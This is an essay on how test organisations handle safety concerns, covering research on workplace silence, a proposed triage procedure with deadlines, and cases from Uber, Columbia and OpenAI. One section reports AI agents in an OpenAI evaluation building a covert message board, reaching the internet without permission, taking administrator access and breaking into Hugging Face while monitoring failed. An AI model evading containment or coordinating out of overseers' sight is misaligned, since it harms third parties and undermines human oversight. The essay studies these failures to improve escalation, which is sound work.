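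More recent research has not filled the gap. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, including testers, engineers and managers. They asked how companies gather evidence and decide that testing is sufficient, rather than how staff raise concerns. They did find that companies used interventions, among other measures, to evaluate a system. Reporting therefore matters beyond a single drive, because if operators don't explain why they took over, the people evaluating the system have to guess the reason.

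### Why people keep quiet

Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a problem or an idea at work with someone who could act on it, and "silence" to mean holding it back. Silence is common even in ordinary offices. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Three in ten feared others would think badly of them, and a quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

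People also fail to report accidents, which are harder to dismiss than a vague worry. Probst and Estrada (2010), in *Accident Under-Reporting Among Employees*, anonymously surveyed 425 workers in five industries with a high risk of injury. For every accident they had reported to their employer, the workers had left 2.48 unreported. They left more accidents unreported where they thought the company cared less about safety, or where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently.

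Much of this research concerns psychological safety, which the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson defined as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a boss. She came to the idea through *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found that the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. She had expected to find fewer errors in the better-led units but found more, which she attributed to nurses there being more willing to report them.

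Eight units are too few to prove this, but if it is true, the number of reports alone is a poor measure of a test site's safety. A site with five concerns a month may be safer than one with fifty, or its operators may have given up reporting. Data from the vehicles can help distinguish the two. Aurora, for example, monitors the rate of hard braking and investigates when it rises. If hard braking becomes more frequent while reports become rarer, the operators have probably stopped reporting.

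*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 136 samples and found a correlation of about 0.5 between psychological safety and how much people share information. This is strong for workplace research but leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained (0.5² = 0.25). Most of the data came from questionnaires, so the cause could also run the other way, with people coming to feel safe because they spoke up and got a good response.

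Status also affects how safe people feel speaking up. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The differences were smaller where the doctors in charge invited other people's views and showed that they valued those views. Safety drivers are in a similar position to the therapists. Of the 26 whom Chu and colleagues interviewed, 24 had no technical background, and they had to tell engineers that their work was faulty.

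Contract work probably makes reporting a concern harder. A company can stop asking for a contractor without giving a reason or going through a dismissal procedure. The contractor may also have to report through an agency that wants to keep its client happy. Aurora and Kodiak both employ their operators directly, though the reason Espinosa gives is that employees are more likely to share the company's values.

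Removing the fear of punishment may not be enough to get people to report concerns. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) used earlier studies and new data to show that psychological safety was more closely related to whether people held things back, while a belief that they had influence was more closely related to whether they spoke up. The driver with the faulty intersection had already dared to report it several times, but he needed evidence that reporting made a difference.

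### Bonuses, discipline and prosecution

The companies in the Chinese study commonly judged drivers by mileage, working hours and accident rate. A driver adds no miles while parked to write a report, and one with a good accident record has a reason not to mention a scraped kerb. Under Uber's bonus criteria in Tempe, a manager could have counted a well-documented concern as initiative or a persistent one as poor collaboration, and operators could not know which judgement to expect.

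It is safer to ensure that people don't lose pay for reporting a concern than to pay them for each report, which would produce many reports but little other benefit. Employers can do this by counting time spent reporting as driving time and not basing individual bonuses on accident numbers.

Discipline creates a harder problem, because some conduct deserves punishment. Uber sorted violations into levels. Hitting a kerb led to retraining. Running a red light could also lead to retraining, but another violation within 90 days could mean dismissal. If the software drives through a red light and the operator brakes too late, the engineers need to know immediately. But an operator who received a warning two months ago may fear that the report will lead to their dismissal. The dismissal rule for phone use may also have discouraged operators from reporting colleagues.

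Evidence from Denmark suggests that people report more when they are less likely to be punished for it. A 2001 law allowed pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes confidentially and without penalty, except in cases such as gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the new system's first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

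Reports probably tripled because Danish controllers reported more of these events, not because they made more errors. If so, they had previously been reporting only about a third of them. But the organisation also trained its staff and promoted the new system, so the legal change may not explain the whole increase. The figures also come from a single country and a profession with much higher status than test driving.

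Test companies could adopt a similar rule by promising not to punish an honest mistake that an operator reports promptly, and by listing the exceptions in advance. The exceptions would include watching television at the wheel, but not braking late because of a wrong guess about the software. Uber moved partly in this direction after the crash, when it told investigators that it used its new gaze cameras for coaching. Kodiak still dismisses drivers immediately for certain violations, such as touching a phone while driving. That is compatible with the rule as long as drivers know they won't be dismissed for reports about the truck.

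A company cannot promise that prosecutors will do the same. The criminal case against the Tempe operator followed a death, and investigators had video and phone records. The case does not show that reporting a near miss is legally dangerous, but operators may still reasonably worry that it is. A company can tell them before testing begins which records it might have to hand over, and can pay for independent legal advice after an accident.

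### A procedure with deadlines

Most of the problems above have practical remedies. An operator who is unsure needs a way to report a doubt as a doubt, and one who expects silence needs a guaranteed reply. The form should take two or three minutes to complete, with the vehicle supplying what it already knows. For the late braking behind cyclists, it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
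|---|---|
| Time, place, speed and software version | Copied from the event tag: Tuesday, 2:10 p.m., 20 mph |
| What happened | Car braked later than usual behind a cyclist |
| What the operator did | Took over and stopped about six feet away |
| Worst likely outcome | Car hits a cyclist from behind |
| Seen before? | Once, last week |
| How sure is the reporter? | Not very, because the road was wet |
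| What should happen now | Avoid streets with cycle lanes until someone has checked |
| Suggested severity | Level 2 |
| Who should get the reply | Both operators |

An event tag doesn't record the worst likely outcome, so the report has a field for it. The certainty field lets drivers report a guess without claiming an engineer's expertise. Drivers also state what should happen now, because a reader can easily mistake a description of a problem for information that requires no action.

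The next step is triage, which means sorting concerns by severity and deciding who must act on each one, and by when. Aurora's arrangement contains part of what is needed. Managers and directors can accept risks up to set levels, and a Safety Review Board chaired by the chief executive considers the higher ones. A test organisation could add deadlines to a scale of this kind:

| Level | Meaning | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
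|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | No plausible way to injure anyone | Triage engineer | 10 working days | Passes to the test lead |
| 2. Moderate | Could injure someone if two safeguards failed | Test lead | 2 working days | Passes to the duty safety officer |
| 3. Serious | Could injure someone if the operator reacted late | Duty safety officer | 4 hours | Affected tests pause; passes to the head of safety |
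| 4. Critical | Could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment | Head of safety | 30 minutes, with tests stopped | Tests stay stopped; passes to the chief executive |

The last column is the most important because it changes what happens when people do nothing. The cars keep driving if a test lead ignores an email, but under this procedure the affected tests pause after four hours if a safety officer ignores a level 3 concern. This gives anyone who wants testing to continue a reason to make sure the concern gets an answer.

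These time limits are illustrations, but an organisation can work out its own. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of causing a $5 million accident in any one car. Each car then adds $50 of expected loss per hour, and a fleet of ten adds $500. An organisation with ten cars that is willing to accept $2,000 of expected loss while it decides has four hours. With 40 cars, like Uber's fleet in Tempe, it would have one hour. Companies should therefore shorten their deadlines as they put more cars on the road, although a larger fleet also produces more concerns to deal with.

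Triage needs its own deadline, or concerns will wait there. The triage engineer could have one hour, after which the severity level suggested by the reporter stands. Anyone should be able to raise the level. Only the safety department should be able to lower it, and only with a written reason, because the people running the test could otherwise avoid a deadline by calling a serious concern moderate.

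The person deciding must choose whether to continue, continue with restrictions, or stop. "Let's monitor it" should count as a decision only if it specifies who will monitor what, and when they will decide again. The reporter then gets a reply with the decision, the reason for it, and the name of anyone with work to do. A reporter who still disagrees can send the concern up one level, once, without asking a supervisor. Anonymous reporters can get the same reply through a numbered case page that requires no name.

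### One concern from start to finish

At 2:10 on Tuesday afternoon, the test car brakes late behind a cyclist. The safety operator takes over, and the second operator tags the event. They finish the drive on streets without cyclists, park at 2:25 and send the form three minutes later.

The triage engineer reads the report at 2:50 and searches the fleet's tags for hard braking near bicycles. Three other crews have tagged similar events in the past two weeks. None filed a report, because each had seen it only once and assumed it was a fluke. The engineer raises the concern from level 2 to level 3, which gives the duty safety officer until 6:50 p.m. to decide. The officer, the test lead and both operators receive a message with the new level and the deadline.

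By 4:30, a software engineer has replayed all four events in simulation. Without a takeover, the car would have stopped in time in three of them and touched the cyclist's rear wheel in the fourth. The engineer adds this to the file, but the duty safety officer is dealing with a collision at another site and has not opened it.

The deadline passes at 6:50. The reporting software alerts the head of safety and tells the shift supervisor to take the cars off all streets with cycle lanes. The evening crews have already had their briefing, so the supervisor calls each car and waits for the crew to repeat the instruction. The last crew confirms at 7:05.

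The head of safety reads the file and decides at 7:20 that the restriction will stay in place until a corrected version has stopped in time behind a dummy cyclist on a closed course, in wet and dry conditions. At 7:30 the two operators and the three crews who had tagged the earlier events get a reply with thanks and a request to file a report next time, even if they have seen something only once.

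The engineers find the cause on Thursday and finish testing a fix the following Wednesday. The head of safety lifts the restriction, and the operators receive a second message explaining what was wrong. Supervisors add the fault to the next morning's briefing so that crews know what to look for if it returns.

The cars used the affected streets for nearly five hours after the event, a long time for a fault that could injure a cyclist. Most of the delay occurred because the safety officer was absent. The organisation should ask why the officer had no deputy, and whether level 3 concerns about people outside the car should lead to an immediate restriction. The file contains the times needed to answer these questions.

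### Why the test lead should not decide alone

A test lead who considers a serious concern has to weigh a delay that is certain against an accident that will probably never happen. The delay will appear in next week's progress report under the test lead's name. Even a conscientious person will find it easy to believe that the wet road was to blame.

Espinosa describes his job at Kodiak as making testing as efficient as possible while maximising safety. Many managers have both duties, which conflict on some days but not most. The procedure above therefore lets test leads decide only moderate concerns, and only for two days.

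After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager and moved its operational safety and training teams there from the operations department. According to the NTSB, the aim was to create checks and balances in the development of the driving system.

The division also introduced "concern reporting", which let any of its employees report an issue and request that testing be suspended. An outside review of its safety culture had recommended more ways for staff to communicate and give feedback. In a letter to Congress, Uber (2020) wrote that it had also revamped its anonymous reporting system and protected people from retaliation for using it.

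A right to request a suspension is weaker than stop authority, because someone else can refuse. That is reasonable for a concern that is serious but not urgent, since one operator may not know that engineers fixed the fault yesterday, or that it affects only one car. Aurora has a similar rule: anyone in the company can ask to halt its road operations, and a team drawn from several departments decides. But a request is of little use if nobody has to answer it, and Uber's letter does not state who had to reply to a concern, or how soon. Uber wrote the letter the day before a hearing, to influence legislation, so it is better evidence of what Uber promised than of how well the scheme worked.

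Independent safety staff usually know less about the software than the people who wrote it. Delays also affect them little, so they may restrict testing too readily. The safety officer should therefore hear from the engineers and the test lead before deciding, if time allows. A test lead who disagrees should be able to appeal to the chief executive, but the restriction should stay in force until the appeal is over.

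The chief executive is also under pressure. The letter about Cruise claimed that employees were afraid to admit their doubts about the launch because of what leaders and investors expected. Aurora's chief executive chairs the board that reviews its highest risks, so the decision rests with someone who can delay a launch but may badly want to avoid doing so. Whenever the chief executive overrules the head of safety, a company could send the case to an outside adviser. Uber and Aurora both set up external safety panels that could have taken such cases.

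### Paperwork and trivial reports

Some managers object that a formal system will create too much paperwork. An operator who notices ten odd things in a shift and spends 20 minutes reporting each would lose more than three hours of testing. Triage staff would have to read about minor problems such as rattling trim and uncomfortable seats, and might get bored and miss a report about the brakes.

The Danish figures partly support the objection. Only about 5 per cent of the 980 reports in the first year concerned aircraft that had come too close together. But the other reports were worth handling in order to learn about some 30 near misses that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. There were about four reports per working day, so one person spending 15 minutes on each could have done the initial review in an hour a day.

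A test organisation can also make reporting less work. Operators can tag every oddity with one press and fill in the form only when they think someone could get hurt. Triage staff can combine duplicate reports, as long as everyone who filed one gets a reply, and deal with minor concerns together once a week. They should be slow to dismiss a single report as trivial, because the tags from the three other crews in the cyclist example each looked trivial until someone put them together. If the form takes more than a few minutes, the organisation should shorten it before blaming operators for not using it.

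Forms should not replace conversation. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed learned most of what they knew about the technology by talking to engineers. A driver needs to be able to ask an engineer, without opening a case, whether some behaviour is normal. If the engineer isn't sure, or the driver is still worried after the answer, one of them should file the report before the next drive.

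## Whether informal channels work as a safety barrier

A driver who asks an engineer over lunch whether the car always brakes this late can get an answer in a minute, faster than by submitting a form. Test organisations depend on such conversations every day, and many also treat them as a safeguard without realising it. A test lead who thinks "somebody would have told me", for example, is relying on other people's willingness to talk. Relying on it is reasonable only if a casual warning usually leads to a decision.

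### When engineers count a safeguard

Chemical engineers face a similar question, because a plant can have a dozen safeguards, some much weaker than they look. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers list each safeguard that could stop a fault from causing an accident and estimate how much it reduces the risk. Under the guidance in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants, they may count a safeguard only if it has four properties.

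The safeguard must be specific, meaning its designers built it to prevent one particular hazardous event. It must be independent, so that it still works when other safeguards against the same event have failed. It must be dependable, meaning its designers have dealt with the ways it could fail. It must also be auditable, so that people can check regularly that it still works. Under the guidance, the safeguard must also reduce risk at least tenfold, so it has to work at least nine times out of ten.

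People can meet this standard. In *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, lets engineers count an operator's response to an alarm as a safety barrier, typically assuming it fails one time in ten. The alarm must be clear, and the operator must have practised a simple written response and have enough time to carry it out.

Plants also keep safeguards that they don't count when assessing whether the plant is safe enough, such as a night watchman who might smell a leak. Similarly, a test organisation can keep conversation as a way to raise concerns while making sure that its testing is safe enough without it.

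### Chat, hallway talk and email

Three common informal channels compare with the standard as follows:

| | Chat message | Hallway remark | Email to an executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Appears among messages on every other subject | Wording depends on the speaker's nerve that day | Can describe one hazard in detail |
| Independent | Most readers are running the test | Most listeners are running the test | Reader is outside the test team but wants the product released on time |
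| Dependable | Works if the right person scrolls back far enough | Works if the right person walks past | Works if the executive opens it and has time to deal with it |
| Auditable | The text survives, but often not what anyone did about it | Nothing survives | The text survives, but nobody counts the emails that got no answer |

The email works best because its writer can explain the hazard to an executive who can stop the test. But the executive has no deadline for responding and may get hundreds of other messages that day.

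Independence from other safeguards is the hardest property to achieve, because the person who reports a problem is usually the one who has to intervene to prevent an accident. An operator who is looking at a phone can neither brake for a pedestrian nor report that the car has trouble detecting pedestrians. Schedule pressure can also disable two safeguards at once, if it leads a company to leave out some monitoring and makes its managers too busy to read a message about the omission.

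An organisation could make a chat channel more dependable by requiring someone to answer within an hour, and could make it auditable by logging each concern and its outcome. These changes would make the channel formal, even though staff would still post their concerns in the same chat.

### What people at OpenAI knew before July 2026

People at OpenAI had seen part of the problem several times before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

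Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised from a shared store of software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, whom it told, or whether it decided anything. The agents went on exchanging messages in June.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. On-call responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the store to post messages to one another and to move through the network. The responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

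Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the store and it stopped working. Responders opened an incident the next day, discovered that agents had gained administrator access, and took the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI believed at the time that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

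On 8 July, agents found a new way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation, and the company learned of the breach only about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate. The next day they found evidence linking the company's own agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI shut down the evaluation and told Hugging Face.

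The responders knew on 27 June that agents were talking to one another, but the leaders still did not know eight days later. The existing channels were fast enough, since an email takes seconds and the first break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert. Apparently no rule required the responders to tell the people who would later decide whether to restart.

The missing information could have changed that decision. To someone who knew only about the outage and the stolen access, the incident looked like a software vulnerability, and patching it was sensible. But some of the agents in the July evaluation ran on a model that had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later investigated and concluded that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. A leader who had known about the board on 6 July would have had reason to ask whether the agents would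 build another.

These events only partly test informal channels. The alert on 27 June went to on-call staff whose job was to deal with it. They made a decision and may have written it down, but what they learned did not reach the leaders. A channel can therefore begin formally and then fail because nobody has a duty to pass the information on. The May observation looks more like an informal warning that led to no action, but OpenAI has published too little about it to be sure.

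The sequence also rests on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers who examined the agents' behaviour, worked within dates that OpenAI set, from 26 June to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's investigation process, so it cannot show who told whom in May.

Early public accounts did not mention the May observation. After two OpenAI researchers described the incident at a security conference in August, tbreak's *OpenAI's AI agents ran a secret message board for months* reported that nobody had noticed the board until it crashed the service. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen agents using the board in May. Its investigators may have needed that long to learn of the May observation, or the speakers may have left it out. If the team had filed its observation in a case record, anyone investigating the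 outage could have found it in July by searching for the name of the software store.

### The emails to OpenAI's executives

In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported for The New York Times that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed.

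The reporters saw the messages, but their sources stayed anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the reporters that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged the company needed to improve its security practices faster.

These emails got further than most informal warnings because they reached people with the authority to change the tests, and those people answered. The concern was well founded, since OpenAI was not running its monitors for misbehaving models on the evaluations that led to the attack. The emails failed at the decision stage because the people weighing the risk were also responsible for the release date.

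A formal channel might have led to the same refusal, but it would have required a named person to record why they accepted the risk, and it would have let the employees appeal to someone who was not responsible for releasing the product. An executive who has to sign a statement that unmonitored tests are acceptable may consider the decision longer than one who is answering an email.

Pusateri's statement that internal channels exist does not show how often a concern raised through them gets a decision.

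### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It is adding rules to its incident response plan that specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The behaviour staff must escalate includes unauthorised coordination between agents, whether a monitor or an employee notices it.

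The system calls staff at any hour for the most severe automated alerts. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. With both measures in place, the activity would stop if staff were unsure or didn't answer, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody decided to end it.

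The new rules would probably have changed what happened on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that the alert was real, so they could not have dismissed it as false. If OpenAI had classed movement through its internal network as severe, the responders would have had to pause the run. They would also have had to bring in other teams, one of which might have known what the team in May had seen.

Under the August plans, staff would triage employees' concerns appropriately, but there was no time limit like the 30 minutes for automated alerts. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A deadline is at least as important for employees' reports of problems that monitors aren't designed to detect, because it is easier to put off a person than an automated alert.

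OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence of safety before work continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue a training run of their most advanced models. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that models must pass before each new stage of development. Such a review can capture informal knowledge if reviewers ask the people who watched the previous stage what they saw.

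### The email before the Tempe crash

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test operations, emailed senior executives and company lawyers about the safety of the self-driving programme. Efrati (2018) published the message in *The Uber Whistleblower's Email*. Miller wrote that accidents routinely damaged test cars, almost every other day in February, and that some operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. He wanted Uber to go back to two operators per car. Five days later, a test car with one operator killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

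Only three full working days separated the email from the crash. Even a conscientious executive might have spent them checking Miller's figures and asking other managers what they thought. The case is therefore weak evidence that executives ignore emails. It more strongly suggests that a serious warning needs an immediate temporary decision, such as grounding the single-operator cars until someone had checked the figures.

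Uber also had months to consider the risk of using lone operators. In the New York Times article *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, Wakabayashi (2018) reported that when the company removed the second person from the car, some employees told managers they feared a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. The employees predicted the problem well, but Uber kept using lone operators until the crash.

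### Columbia and the missing photographs

A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. NASA engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) describes three requests for images that staff made in the first week, all outside the official procedure. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, asked in an email: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

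On 22 January, a shuttle manager phoned a Defense Department representative to request the images, and the representative began to look into it. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the images. She found no one who did and ended the request the same day. A NASA liaison officer later wrote to the military that the episode showed such requests needed to go through official channels.

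Rocha drafted a second email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up during its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Photographs might not have saved them, but the board thought NASA could have attempted a rescue with another shuttle if it had found the damage early enough.

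One informal phone call got the military working on the problem within hours, but the request was just as easy to cancel. No file listed who wanted the images and why, so Ham could look for a requirement and find none, even though people in several parts of NASA wanted the images. The engineers also needed the images to show how serious the damage was, but they had to show that it was serious before they could get them.

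In a formal request, the engineers could have given their uncertainty as a reason for taking the photographs, and anyone who refused would have had to explain why the wing was safe. In practice, NASA required the engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe.

### How much a chain of people loses

Suppose that a warning has to pass four steps. A tester notices the problem with a probability of 0.9, tells somebody with a probability of 0.7, and that message reaches a person with authority with a probability of 0.6. That person acts on it with a probability of 0.5. The chance that the warning gets all the way through is

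0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

These numbers are invented, but none would be unusually bad for a workplace. At each step the warning is at least as likely to be passed on as to stop, yet about four times out of five it doesn't get through all the steps. A channel that works 19 per cent of the time reduces accidents by at most 19 per cent, and engineers would want a 90 per cent reduction before counting it as a safety barrier.

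Improving one step is not enough. If managers acted on 90 per cent of the warnings they received, instead of half, the chance of all four steps succeeding would rise to only 34 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each step would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time (0.9^¼ ≈ 0.974). People who notice something vague at the end of a shift will not report it that reliably unless the organisation makes reporting very easy.

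Repeated warnings may not solve the problem. If three people raised the same concern, each with an independent 19 per cent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 47 per cent of the time (1 − 0.81³ ≈ 0.47). It would take eleven people to reach 90 per cent.

But informal warnings about one test tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose that the 0.5 at the last step means that half of all managers act on any warning that reaches them, while the other half are so worried about the schedule that they act on none. If every warning goes to the same manager, a crowd of worried testers makes little difference:

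| Number of warnings | Chance of action if warnings are independent | Chance of action if one manager decides on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 47% | 38% |
| 11 | 90% | 50% |

With one manager, the chance cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many people speak up. Giving people a way to reach a second decision-maker who does not share the manager's deadline can help more than sending the manager ten more messages.

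An ignored warning can also weaken later ones. A tester who hears that a manager dismissed a colleague's concern may not bother to raise their own. If testing then continues without an accident, the manager may take this as proof that the first concern was exaggerated, and hear a second warning as an old complaint.

Even independent reports may not reinforce one another if nobody puts them together. Columbia's managers never combined the three requests into one case. At OpenAI, the team in May and the responders in June each saw agents using the same kind of channel. Either group might have been more worried if it had known what the other saw. A shared record would have let the responders find the team's observation.

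### The case for informal talk

Researchers who study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents have often been impressed by how much the staff talk. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed American aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. As aircraft landed, nearly everyone involved was constantly talking and checking over several channels at once. This sounded chaotic to an outsider, but experienced sailors were listening for anything that did not fit the routine and reacted to it almost immediately.

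A form could not replace informal conversation, where people can raise concerns the form's designer didn't think of and can start with "this might be nothing, but". An engineer who hears a normally calm driver sound shaken also learns something that a severity level of 2 would not convey. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe argue that reliable organisations pay close attention to such weak signals and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

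Aircraft carriers combine informal talk with other safeguards. Their crews train together, work within sight or earshot of one another, and have standard responses to danger, such as waving off an aircraft that is about to land, which even junior sailors can do. A remark on a flight deck therefore reaches someone who knows what it means and can act within seconds. A chat message about an unwatched agent, sent to colleagues in another time zone, has none of these advantages.

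Another limit is that the researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, so the studies cannot show how many organisations with equally lively conversation had accidents.

Reports can also stall in formal channels, and sometimes only an informal message gets them moving. The New York Times described such a case at OpenAI in September 2026. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw that could expose users' private chats and reported it through the company's official programme. The report made no progress there, and reached the right engineers only after one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, all of whom responded.

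Wardle's friends did what the official programme should have done. His experience is a good reason to let people go around a blocked channel, but not to rely on friendships, because a student who found the same flaw and knew nobody at OpenAI might still be waiting.

People are also easily frightened out of raising concerns informally. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that the freedom to raise concerns without fear and well-defined procedures were both essential to safety, and they believed that the way OpenAI dismissed them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI maintained that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that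 nobody had lost a job for raising safety concerns.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, people can suddenly stop talking about safety concerns without any sign that a safeguard has been lost. Informal talk is therefore especially unsuitable as the only protection against a serious hazard.

### Why ignored warnings look so clear afterwards

All these cases come from investigations and news stories that began with something going wrong. People who know how a story ended judge the earlier decisions more harshly, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) demonstrated a closely related effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the harm was temporary, and others read the same case with permanent harm. The share who rated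 the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent, although the care described was the same.

News coverage can have a similar effect. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but in May nobody knew there would be a breach. The team may have thought it was looking at another of the curious tricks the model often tried. OpenAI's own documents, published on the same day, differ in how harshly they judge the response. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but uses "should" in the shorter summary.

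Accident reports also leave out the warnings that worked. Suppose staff give ten informal warnings in one year about faults that will each cause an accident unless fixed, and managers act on five of them. Investigators study the five accidents that follow and find an ignored warning before each one. Anyone who read only their reports would conclude that informal warnings always fail, when half of them had worked. There may also have been hundreds of warnings about harmless faults, which made the important ones harder to pick out.

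One way to correct for hindsight is to ask whether a sensible rule, written before the test, would have required a different decision. The June evaluation depended on isolating agents from one another and from the rest of the network, and the responders had found agents breaking out. A rule that staff must pause a test when its containment fails would have been reasonable even if Hugging Face had never been harmed. So the decision to continue on 27 June looks like a mistake even without knowing what happened in July.

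The executives who answered Miller's email are harder to criticize in this way if they had started to investigate, because no ordinary rule would have required them to finish within three days. The Columbia managers fall between the two cases. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, which made the new strike seem familiar. But a rule to photograph a wing whenever engineers cannot estimate the damage would not have required anyone to foresee the accident.

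Correcting for hindsight makes the people involved look less careless, but the channels no more reliable. Even the hypothetical managers who acted on half of the important warnings would fall far short of nine in ten.

### How to use informal channels

Informal channels are good for asking questions, comparing half-formed doubts, and alerting somebody quickly. They also help people find the right recipient for a formal report or get attention for one that has stalled. A test lead should encourage these uses but also consider whether the test would be safe enough if nobody happened to mention a problem. If it would not be, the test needs another safeguard before it starts.

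The simplest improvement is to make whoever hears a concern responsible for reporting it. A new contractor may not know that a worrying remark in chat belongs in the reporting system, but the engineer who reads it can know. The engineer should copy the message into a case, name the person who raised it and send that person the case number. This takes two minutes and doesn't slow the original conversation. In an emergency, staff should likewise phone the person who can stop the test first, then write down what happened once the system is safe.

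If this rule and a firm deadline raised the probability of each of the last two steps in the chain to 0.95, a warning would get through 57 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57). That is three times the earlier rate but still below the engineers' standard, because some people would miss the problem and others would keep quiet. Tests that could seriously hurt someone therefore also need barriers that work when nobody speaks, such as automatic braking for a car or a network that an agent cannot leave.

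Test leads can also collect informal knowledge before restarting a test, when it matters most. They should ask everyone who has watched the test or been on call since the last review what surprised them, and record the answers. On 6 July 2026, test leads would have had to ask the responders who had handled the alert nine days earlier and already knew about the message board.

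## Taking a concern outside the organisation

A test can endanger people with no connection to the organisation running it, and they often need to know about a problem before the organisation has finished investigating it. Doctors treating a pedestrian need to know that a car dragged her as well as hitting her, and the owner of a server needs to know how an agent broke in.

Outsiders differ in what they can do about a concern. The people affected can protect themselves, and a regulator can demand records or order a halt. An independent evaluator can check the organisation's account, though usually only with its permission. Journalists can publish what a company has kept quiet. OpenAI acknowledged some of its incidents only after others had reported them publicly, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

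### What the law requires

The main American rule for vehicles is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. It applies to the manufacturers and operators that the agency has served with it. California places additional duties on companies with test permits.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

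| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
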